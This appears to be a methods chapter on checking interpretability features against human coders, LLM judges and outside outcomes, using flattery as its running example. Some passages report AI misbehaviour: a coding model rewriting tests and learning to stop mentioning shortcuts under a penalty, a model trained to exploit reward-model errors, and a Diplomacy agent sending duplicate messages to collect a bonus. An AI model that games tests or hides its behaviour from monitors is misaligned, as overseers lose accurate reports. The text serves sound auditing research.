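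A measure that finds every admission of a behaviour may still be a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a developer penalises a coding model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, such as making a test easier to pass. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In a hypothetical case, the model takes shortcuts in 400 of 1,000 tasks both before and after this training, but the number of tasks in which it openly discusses them falls from 300 to 100.

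A feature might be active whenever the model discusses taking a shortcut and at no other time. It would pass every test for detecting such discussion. If an auditor compared transcripts from before and after the training and the feature's count fell from 300 to 100, the auditor might report that the model takes shortcuts a third as often, even if it takes them as often as before and only mentions them less.

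Tool calls can reveal some behaviour that an agent never mentions. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that faulty code passes, the transcript contains the edit, and a feature could in principle respond to it. To check whether it does, the auditor can compare the original transcript with a copy that deletes only the sentence admitting to the edit. If the feature is no longer active on the copy, it was tracking the admission, and the auditor needs another way to count the edits, such as comparing the test files before and after each task.

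## How should a feature be checked against human coding?

To measure how often a "flatters the user" feature classifies real transcripts correctly, an auditor needs a label for each transcript that does not depend on the feature. Social scientists get such labels from trained coders, using a method called content analysis. Coders make mistakes too, so much of the procedure is for checking how reliable they are.

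### From the concept to the codes

The auditor starts with a codebook, which defines the concept, gives rules for what counts and what doesn't, and includes examples. It should be based on the concept, not on the feature's label. If the label is "praise" and the coders look for praise, good agreement shows only that the label fits. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes a check of that kind on features used to search medical texts. Five medical experts read a feature's label and a passage, then predicted whether the feature was active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. This is encouraging about the labels, although the features came from the 60 with the best automated interpretation scores. It doesn't show whether any of the features captures a concept that a doctor would want to measure.

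If the auditor keeps to the definition of flattery as undeserved praise for the user or the user's work, coders need the whole transcript, including the poem or program the user submitted. The codebook also has to settle whether "Great question!" counts, whether praise counts when the user asked for encouragement, and whether calmly endorsing a false belief is flattery or something else. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. It defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and considers only cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. Gushing over a brilliant user would count as sycophantic praise but not as undeserved praise, so the same feature could have different error rates under the paper's definition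 and the auditor's.

At least two coders then practise on transcripts outside the final sample, and the auditor rewrites any rules the coders interpret differently. After that, each coder works through the final sample alone, without seeing the activations, the feature's label or the name of the model that wrote the reply, because a coder who knows that the feature was active will look harder for flattery.

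Before the coders discuss their codes, the auditor measures how well they agree. The coders then resolve disputed transcripts by discussion, or a third coder decides, and the auditor judges the feature against the final codes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who each mark 5% of transcripts at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither marked the transcript. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

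$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of marking but marked at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between coders on the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from all the coders' labels pooled together. For two coders giving yes-or-no answers, the two measures are usually close. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales.

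Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a more lenient scale, on which they labelled a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary.

Codes for flattery and related behaviour may well fall short of the stricter standard. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 exchanges without discussing them. Pairs agreed on the final classification 86.1% of the time, but alpha was 0.67. They agreed 80.6% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46, on whether the user had given the model a cue to go along with.

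A common objection is that both measures give unduly low values for rare categories, even when coders mostly agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each of these, alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed more than 85% of the time. With so few positive texts, changing a single label can change alpha a lot.

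Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online backlash over OpenAI's GPT-4o, uses AC1 as its main measure because several of its codes are rare. For a code that applied to about 7% of the posts, AC1 was 0.97 and kappa was 0.82. The worked example below shows that AC1 can be far too lenient for an audit.

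High agreement can also depend on shared knowledge that the codebook leaves out. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements in which European governments claim credit for the results of EU summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The team had probably settled some hard cases in conversation without writing down the answers. An auditor can check for this by giving the finished codebook to someone who did not take part in the training.

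### The feature against the coders

Suppose the auditor compares the coders' final codes for 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts with the "flatters the user" feature. The figures are invented.

| | Coders: flattery | Coders: no flattery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The feature matches the coders on 960 of the 1,000 transcripts, an accuracy of 96%, but a feature that was never active would score 95%. Precision and recall are each 30 out of 50, or 60%. Specificity is 930 out of 950, or about 98%. It is high mainly because most transcripts contain no flattery.

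For kappa, $p_o$ is 0.96. The feature and the coders each mark 5% of transcripts, so $p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.58$$

Alpha is also about 0.58. AC1 is 0.96, but it would be 0.95 even for a feature that was never active, so it is a poor choice here.

If half of the transcripts had been flattering and the feature had made the same 40 mistakes, kappa would have been 0.92. The higher value makes sense, at least for someone who wants to count flattery, because missing 20 flattering replies out of 500 is much less serious than missing 20 out of 50. Critics of kappa can still call this unfair, since the number of mistakes is the same. It is best to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

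The feature and the coders each mark 50 transcripts as flattering, but only because the feature's false alarms and misses happen to be equal in number. On another model's transcripts they may not be equal, and the feature would then give the wrong rate of flattery. The estimate of recall is also rough, because the sample has only 50 flattering transcripts. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

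### Finding what the feature misses

An auditor can save work by coding only the 50 transcripts on which the feature is active instead of all 1,000, but this measures the feature's precision and not its recall. If 30 of the 50 are flattering, precision is 60%. Recall also depends on the other 950 transcripts, which nobody has coded. It is 100% if none of them are flattering and 6% if 470 are.

A stratified sample can reveal misses with less coding than a large random sample. The auditor divides the transcripts into groups, codes a random sample from each, and weights each coded transcript by the number of transcripts it represents. It helps to have a second, independent signal of where misses may be. In the next example, an auditor can code 800 of 100,000 transcripts and uses a cheap LLM judge as the second signal.

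| Group | Transcripts | Coded | Flattering | Weight | Estimated total flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Feature inactive, judge suspects flattery | 3,000 | 200 | 50 | 15 | 750 |
| Neither | 95,000 | 400 | 1 | 237.5 | about 238 |

The estimated recall is 1,200 out of 2,188, or 55%. Without the weights, it would be 120 out of 171, or 70%, because the sample heavily over-represents the transcripts that the feature caught. A simple random sample of 800 would have contained only 17 or 18 flattering transcripts.

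The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the same method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform has missed. It notes that a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people make the final decision on every sampled comment. The gain in precision can be large. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten groups instead of at random cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

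The third group is the main weakness in the recall estimate, because each coded transcript there stands for 237.5 others. If the coders had found no flattery in that group, the estimated recall would have been 62%, and with three cases it would have been 45%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a standard remedy, Neyman allocation, which assigns more coding to groups whose labels vary more. Its usual form also accounts for group size, and here it would assign about 540 of the 800 codings to the third group. The auditor should also shuffle the groups together before coding, so that the coders can't guess which transcripts the feature marked.

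### Can an LLM judge take the coders' place?

Two coders spending five minutes on each of those 800 transcripts would need about 130 hours between them. An LLM judge can apply the same codebook to all 100,000. Researchers usually justify this by comparing the judge with people on a small sample. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether replies suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. Three annotators labelled each of 300 replies. The judge matched their majority verdict 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.63), while the annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time.

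The judge seems to have done better than the people, but the comparison is unfair to them because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's and so easier to agree with. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by leaving out one annotator at a time and testing whether that annotator or the judge agrees better with the rest.

Suppose coders A and B call a reply flattering, C does not, and the judge does. With C left out, the judge agrees with both remaining coders and C with neither, so the judge wins. With A left out, A and the judge each agree with one of the two remaining coders, and a tie counts as a success for both. Over all the transcripts, $\rho^f_j$ is the judge's share of successes against coder $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ is the coder's share against the judge. A statistical test then checks whether

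$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But a model can pass by mostly giving the most common label, which is a problem for auditing rare behaviour. For example, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. The small model Mistral passed on this aspect because it also gave mostly fives. Similarly, if only 5% of replies are flattering, a judge that always answers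 "no" can do worse than a coder on at most about 5% of all replies, so it would easily pass with an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for skewed labels, which an auditor of rare behaviour should use.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is better protected against this problem. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement, $1-\alpha$, rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. If the coders' alpha is 0.70, the alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.67. A judge that always answered "no" would normally lower alpha by much more than that.

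On 20 datasets, language model judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20. Results depended heavily on the task, and judges can fail even where people agree closely. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90. With the standard prompt, including the best judge lowered that agreement to 0.61.

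Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with correct answers on one dataset of labelled photographs. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. They find that about 100 items are often enough. But if 5% of transcripts contain flattery, a random sample of 100 would include only about five examples, so an auditor should plan on many more transcripts.

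*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can also replace people in judging topics. Crowd workers read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and named it, then rated and ranked seven other documents by how well they fitted the name. The study covered eight topics from each of three topic models on each of two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. Language models did the same tasks, ranking the documents by comparing them in pairs. On individual documents, the better language models did at least as well as a typical crowd worker in the alternative annotator test. Their rankings of whole topics matched people's less well, though about as closely as one person's matched everyone else's. NPMI, the standard automatic coherence score, was almost unrelated to people's rankings.

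An auditor could use this method to screen hundreds of features for coherence by showing the language model the replies on which each feature is active. This check would not show whether a feature tracks flattery, because the category comes from the feature's own examples. Hoyle and colleagues also point out that their method imitates a single annotator, while the clearest sign of a bad topic is often disagreement among several annotators.

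Nakamura and colleagues make the strongest case for replacing coders. Their three coders were the authors, all doctoral students in political science, and 13 language models applied the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models but the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less well than the models did.

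This shows that recent models can match careful people who have only a codebook, but not that they can match a trained team. The coders had no practice round and did not discuss hard cases, so the comparison probably understates what trained coders would achieve, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the codebooks also came from short descriptions in the published articles, which GPT-5.5 helped to turn into instructions, though the main findings held in a separate check with three original codebooks. The results justify trying an LLM judge in an audit, but the auditor would still need to test it on flattery.

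### When language models check one another

A feature can go through an audit without anyone comparing it with human judgement. In the ten-model comparison by Jiang and colleagues, for example, language models produced the activations, labels, hypotheses and verdicts, so the final check could not catch a mistake that all the models shared.

Suppose that the "flatters the user" feature from the worked example and an LLM judge both mistake enthusiasm for flattery. Each marks 50 of the 1,000 transcripts, with 45 in common. Kappa between them is 0.89, which most researchers would report as excellent validation, even though the feature's kappa with the human coders is 0.58.

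Shared errors of this kind occur. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how language models describe their own character with how others rate samples of their behaviour. LLM judges' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. A researcher who had used only LLM judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate. The LLM judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated much more strongly with reply length (0.87) than the human ratings did (0.44).

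The usual precaution is to use several judges, or one from another company, but this helps less with errors that models share than with errors peculiar to one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge that graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Some judges also overrated models from their own provider. Because a judge may be more lenient towards one model than another, an auditor comparing two models needs human codes for replies from both.

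Human coding can keep validation from being circular because it provides evidence that does not come from a language model. People can write their own codebook and use it to code a few hundred transcripts without seeing the feature's label or the judge's verdicts. Once the judge has passed a test against those codes, the auditor can use it on the remaining transcripts, because its agreement with people has been measured. Validation becomes circular again if a language model drafts the codebook from texts on which the feature is active, or if coders only approve verdicts that the judge has already given.

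### When the coders disagree, or are wrong

When a measure and the human codes disagree, Tai and Li propose reading five to ten mismatches of each common kind and sorting them by cause. In their study, a language model applied published codebooks, and a mismatch could come from a model error, a defect in the codebook, a wrong or inconsistent human label, or a question that the concept's definition leaves open. They revise the codebook only for defects that recur and then test the revision on new texts.

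One codebook that Tai and Li revised sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. It defined assassination as deliberate targeting but also applied the category to reports of bodies found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added a requirement that the report show the killers had singled out the victim, and they clarified the rules for the category "other". On new texts, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They left the rules unchanged where the human labels were at fault, as when almost identical reports of security forces destroying militants' houses had received different codes.

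The method is risky for validating a feature, because an auditor can always improve agreement by rewriting the definition of flattery until it fits the feature. Tai and Li themselves warn that a higher F1 does not mean a revision is right. In one case, a revision based on one language model's errors improved that model's performance but worsened another's. It is safer to finalise the codebook using human coders' disagreements before looking at the feature.

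Clearer rules can remove a lot of disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, their own alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some disagreement remains even with good rules. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.86 to 0.87 on whether a model's answer was sycophantic, but only 0.35 to 0.46 on the type of drift in its reasoning. An LLM judge's agreement with the annotators on drift type was about as low. When people agree this little, even a perfect feature would get a low score against any one annotator's labels.

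A low score may reflect incomplete instructions rather than a hopelessly vague concept. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on 18 coding tasks. On empathy in peer-support conversations, every model scored below the 33 points expected from random guessing. But an older, smaller model trained on human labels for the task had scored 72 in 2023. The labels evidently followed a consistent pattern that the instructions did not convey. An auditor who saw only the language models' results might have wrongly concluded that the concept was too vague to code.

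Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence when people and language models differ. In their study, the models disagreed most with people, and with one another, on the texts that people also disagreed about. They suggest reporting a range to account for such texts. If 40 of 1,000 replies clearly flatter the user, 930 clearly don't and 30 could reasonably be read either way, the rate of flattery is between 4% and 7%. They recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible, since missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow. Requiring coders to label all 30 "no flattery" would raise their agreement but make the measure less valid.

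Human coding is the standard for some concepts and just one more measure for others. Flattery is partly a matter of how a reply comes across to people, so careful readers can judge it with an authority that a language model lacks. However, readers may differ by culture or age, and a language model judge can pass a test against the whole group while following only its majority. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when readers differ in this way. The coders' opinion matters much less for a claim like "all the tests passed", because the auditor can run the tests.

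## Do the features predict anything beyond the text they were drawn from?

Features and the labels from coders and LLM judges are all based on the same transcripts, so they can agree and still be wrong about what produced the text. This is why Grimmer and Stewart also compared their Senate topics with outside events.

An auditor can test a feature against something outside the text in several ways. One is to check whether the feature changes when a known cause does. If a developer removes flattering replies from a model's training data, a "praise" feature should become rarer in the retrained model's transcripts. Another is to check whether the feature predicts an outcome. If users enjoy flattery, replies with the feature should get better ratings in data that the auditor has not yet examined. A third is to check whether knowing about the feature helps people make a correct judgement, such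 as which of two replies came from the more flattering model. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, exclamation marks might predict good ratings without helping anyone recognise flattery.

### A stray sentence in the training data

The clearest case of a known cause comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies from this data and looked for prompt features that tended to occur with particular reply features. Features for maths, lists and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, tended to occur with features for "hope". The labels alone did not show why, but reading the pairs revealed that many replies to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", because the model that generated the data had received a formatting instruction to include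 it. A language model asked to find correlations in the data missed this correlation.

The correlation led to a prediction that, if Tulu-3 had learned the habit, some kinds of prompt would trigger it. Jiang and colleagues listed five properties of prompts that might trigger the sentence, checked that the training examples containing it had these properties, and then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied in them. Tulu-3 produced the sentence when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character. It also did so for some coding problems with these properties, where the sentence made less sense. It produced the sentence less often for single questions without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never produced it.

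This is good evidence because the prediction came before the test and anyone can find the sentence with a text search. The comparison with Meta's version is weaker than it looks, since the two models differ in all of their fine-tuning. Retraining Tulu-3 with only that sentence removed would be a conclusive test. The result also supports the hypothesis more than it supports the features, because "hope" was a poor description of a formatting habit and the features helped only by leading someone to the right examples.

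Jiang and colleagues also found that, across five generations of OpenAI models, features for role-play in prompts increasingly occurred with features for treating objects as people in replies. They generated 185 new role-play prompts to test this correlation. According to an LLM judge, newer models personified objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. Because the prompts were new, the result tests a real prediction, but it depends on what the judge counts as personification, whereas the Tulu-3 test only had to check for a string of words.

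### A planted objective

Researchers can also plant the cause of a behaviour themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade replies during training. This included exploiting the reward models' supposed errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

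Three of the teams found the objective. Their methods included searching sparse autoencoder features, trying to provoke revealing replies and analysing the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. Features therefore contributed to a correct diagnosis, but the successful teams had several kinds of access, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with features alone.

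These features also came from the audited model's own activations. An auditor who runs transcripts through a separate reader model might notice the chocolate, but would be much less likely to find the reason for it.

### Predicting clicks, parties and ratings

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed method for predicting outcomes. The same five people wrote the position paper by Peng and colleagues, which cites this work as one of two main successes.

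One method trains a small autoencoder, with roughly a thousand features, on embeddings of the texts being studied. A regression then picks the 20 features that together best predict an outcome, and GPT-4o writes a label for each. Next, GPT-4o-mini marks which labels apply to texts not used in the earlier steps. A label passes if these marks predict the outcome after accounting for the other 19 labels. The threshold is strict (p below 0.0025) because, with 20 labels, there are 20 chances for one to pass by luck.

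One dataset comes from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article. The task is to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. Headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared did better by 16 percentage points, while those that asked the reader a question did worse by 12. The other two datasets were restaurant reviews paired with their star ratings and US Congress speeches paired with the speaker's party. Across all three datasets, 45 of 60 labels passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods, including a topic model.

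Most of the individual effects on clicks are small. Each label that passed on the headlines had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58 when used alone, only a little better than guessing. All 20 together reached 0.69, which is still useful for research, since five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines reached only 0.59.

Because the headlines were randomly assigned, the differences in clicks can be attributed to them. But a headline that mentions shock usually differs from its rival in other ways too, so finding out whether shock itself attracts readers would require pairs that differ only in that respect.

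A feature can predict well in new data and still be misinterpreted. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speech. But the speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and the majority party handles much of the procedural business, so the phrase may indicate which party was in control rather than anything about Republicans. It predicted party in the held-out speeches because they came from the same Congress. Speeches from after the Democrats took control in 2007 would be a better test.

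In the restaurant reviews, complaints about rude staff predicted low ratings, but the same person wrote the complaint and chose the stars, often within a few minutes. The rating is therefore barely independent of the text. An auditor can learn more from a user's thumbs-up on a model's reply, because the user didn't write the reply.

### How much can a bad label lose?

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a label can fall short of its feature. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the label applies, and $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1. They define the feature's separation score as

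$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

which is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature. $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the label. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision and recall here compare the feature with its label.

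Suppose users approve of 70% of replies on which a "praise" feature is active and 50% of the others, so the separation score is 0.20. If the feature is active on 5% of replies, the label fits 5% of replies, and precision and recall are both 95%, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The approval rate for replies that fit the label must then differ from the rate for the rest by at least about 15 percentage points. If precision and recall are both 60%, the right-hand side is 0.42, which is larger than the separation score, so the label might not predict approval at all.

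The formula gives the worst-case loss, and the actual loss will usually be smaller. But an auditor with a mediocre label can't assume that a result about the feature also holds for the label. Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the label itself on new texts.

### What people reward

Developers often train models on preference data, in which people choose the better of two replies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used features to find out what people favour when they make these choices. This is relevant to flattery because a model that learns from people's choices may learn to do whatever pleases them.

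In one study, an autoencoder was trained on the difference between the embeddings of two replies that people had chosen between. A feature is positive if the first reply has more of some property and negative if the second does. The autoencoder used only 32 features per dataset, with about four active on each pair. Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the features achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for so few features.

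In the Community Alignment dataset, people were 12 points more likely to choose replies that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, while people on Reddit preferred a critical stance. An auditor who tested only one of these groups could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what people in general prefer.

The strangest finding in Community Alignment was that replies emphasising sustainability lost 34 points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The feature therefore predicts choices well, but "people dislike sustainability" would be a bad interpretation of it. Movva and colleagues also say they can't be sure that any of their features cause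 people's choices.

Movva and colleagues also tested one feature by changing the training data. In data from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, people strongly preferred replies that complied with a request over replies that refused it. The feature marked pairs in which one reply refused and the other often contained unsafe content. They took the 1,000 pairs with the most extreme values of this feature, swapped the preferred and rejected replies, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, did not noticeably fall.

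This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because swapping the pairs' labels should not have improved safety so much if the feature had mostly marked unrelated pairs. But the experiment used only the most extreme pairs, so it provides little evidence about pairs where the feature is weakly active or about unsafe replies that the feature misses. A simple search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same examples.

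Three outside machine learning researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", so it is evidence of face validity. Only one of the studies here directly tests whether such ratings correspond to actual help.

### Watching a model learn Diplomacy

That study is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026). They analysed the training of a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, make promises and often break them. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it played many games and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only one of the two 25-step training runs produced a better player. Together the runs produced 6,400 transcripts of about 50,000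 tokens each.

Yan and colleagues passed the transcripts through a reader model, Gemma 3 27B, in overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. The reader model's autoencoder has about 262,000 features. They counted activations only on text the agent wrote, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. They used 900 transcripts from the successful run for most of this work.

Yan and colleagues knew the exact cause of one behaviour they found. The scoring rules gave the agent a small bonus of 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and a feature showed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages, an easy way to collect the bonus. When they looked more closely, they found that it was also writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no bonus. They counted both kinds of duplicate by keyword matching, and the counts closely followed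 the features' activity. Both behaviours became more common late in training.

The keyword check involves no language model, so it could not share the reader model's mistakes, and it confirms that the duplicates were real. Yan and colleagues' explanation, that a rewarded habit spread to a similar unrewarded action, is plausible but less certain, because the agent might have become more repetitive for some other reason. Only a run without the message bonus could rule that out.

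Another finding looks more like a prediction. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, when the successful one began to earn more. But from step 6, a classifier using 20 features could distinguish their transcripts with an AUC above 0.8. A single feature, which was active when the agent used the *finish_phase* tool to end a phase of the game, accounted for most of the difference. It became more active in the successful run and stayed roughly flat in the other, where the agent had not learned to end its turn properly.

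A warning three steps ahead would be valuable when the training costs about $30,000. But Yan and colleagues found the feature after they knew how both runs had ended, and any two training runs will differ in some way before their rewards diverge. The classifier predicted which of these two runs a transcript came from, not whether a new run would fail. To test that, they would need to apply the feature to several more runs, with a cut-off chosen beforehand. Counting the tool calls directly would also be simpler than using a reader model once someone knows what to look for.

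### Hypotheses that seem helpful and hypotheses that help

Yan and colleagues generated hypotheses about how the agent changed during training, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums". Some hypotheses came from single features. Others came from Meta-Features, which are groups of features with similar labels. A language model formed these groups and described what the features in each had in common. The remaining hypotheses came from summaries of the transcripts, without using features. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the transcripts and then summarised those summaries, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the result.

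Three developers who built the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether a hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further. Yan and colleagues then used language models, and later people, to test whether the hypotheses helped with a task that had a right answer.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Rated clear by experts | Significantly helped LLM judges | Raised people's accuracy |
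|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| LLM summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |

The hypotheses from summaries got the best expert ratings but did worst on both tasks. An auditor who relied only on the ratings would have chosen the wrong method, at least for this purpose.

In the task, a judge sees two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five steps of training and one from the last five, and has to say which came earlier. Judges from three model families did this with and without each hypothesis. Without a hypothesis, they were mostly guessing, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.04). Kappa rose to 0.61 when they were given one. The most useful hypothesis, that the agent increasingly corrected itself mid-thought, raised accuracy by 53 points. Another,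 that the agent adopted the persona of Napoleon, raised it by 47.

These gains are less impressive than they look because of how Yan and colleagues chose the excerpts. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they took the late excerpt from places where the corresponding feature was active and drew the early excerpt at random. The next table shows the effect of this selection, assuming a judge who always recognises the behaviour, picks the excerpt that shows it as the later one, and guesses if both or neither do.

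| How often excerpts show the behaviour | Accuracy, both excerpts random | Accuracy, late excerpt chosen where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% early, 30% late | 60% | 95% |
| 10% early, 10% late | 50% | 95% |

In the second row the behaviour did not change during training, yet the hypothesis that it increased would pass easily. Passing the test therefore shows mainly that the descriptions fit the places where the features are active, rather than that the agent changed. Evidence of change comes from the features' correlations with training step, which Yan and colleagues had already used to select them. For a few features, including those behind the Napoleon persona, keyword counts also support the conclusion that the agent changed.

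The paper also reports results with both excerpts chosen at random. The average gain from features was then 7 points instead of 8, and the gain from summaries was 8.3 points either way. The small drop is somewhat reassuring but surprising, because random excerpts should have made the task much harder. The paper doesn't give this comparison separately for grouped features, so readers can't tell how many of the 26 successes would remain with random excerpts. Its examples are also puzzling. The three single-feature hypotheses and three summary hypotheses it lists all have p-values above 0.05, although it reports 9 significant hypotheses from single features and 3 from summaries.

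### Thirty-two people

The human study used the same kind of task and the same method for choosing excerpts. Thirty-two volunteers judged which of two excerpts came later, first without a hypothesis and then with one for the same pairs. Without a hypothesis, their accuracy was 48%, about the same as guessing.

People's accuracy varied widely with the hypothesis they were given. They were right every time when told that the agent increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain". Hypotheses about imperial role-play and ultimatums raised accuracy to 83% and 80%, respectively. Accuracy fell to 20% with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly used foreign languages, and to 0% with a summary's claim that it struggled less with its tools. Averaged across hypotheses, accuracy was 57% for those from grouped features and 32% for those from summaries.

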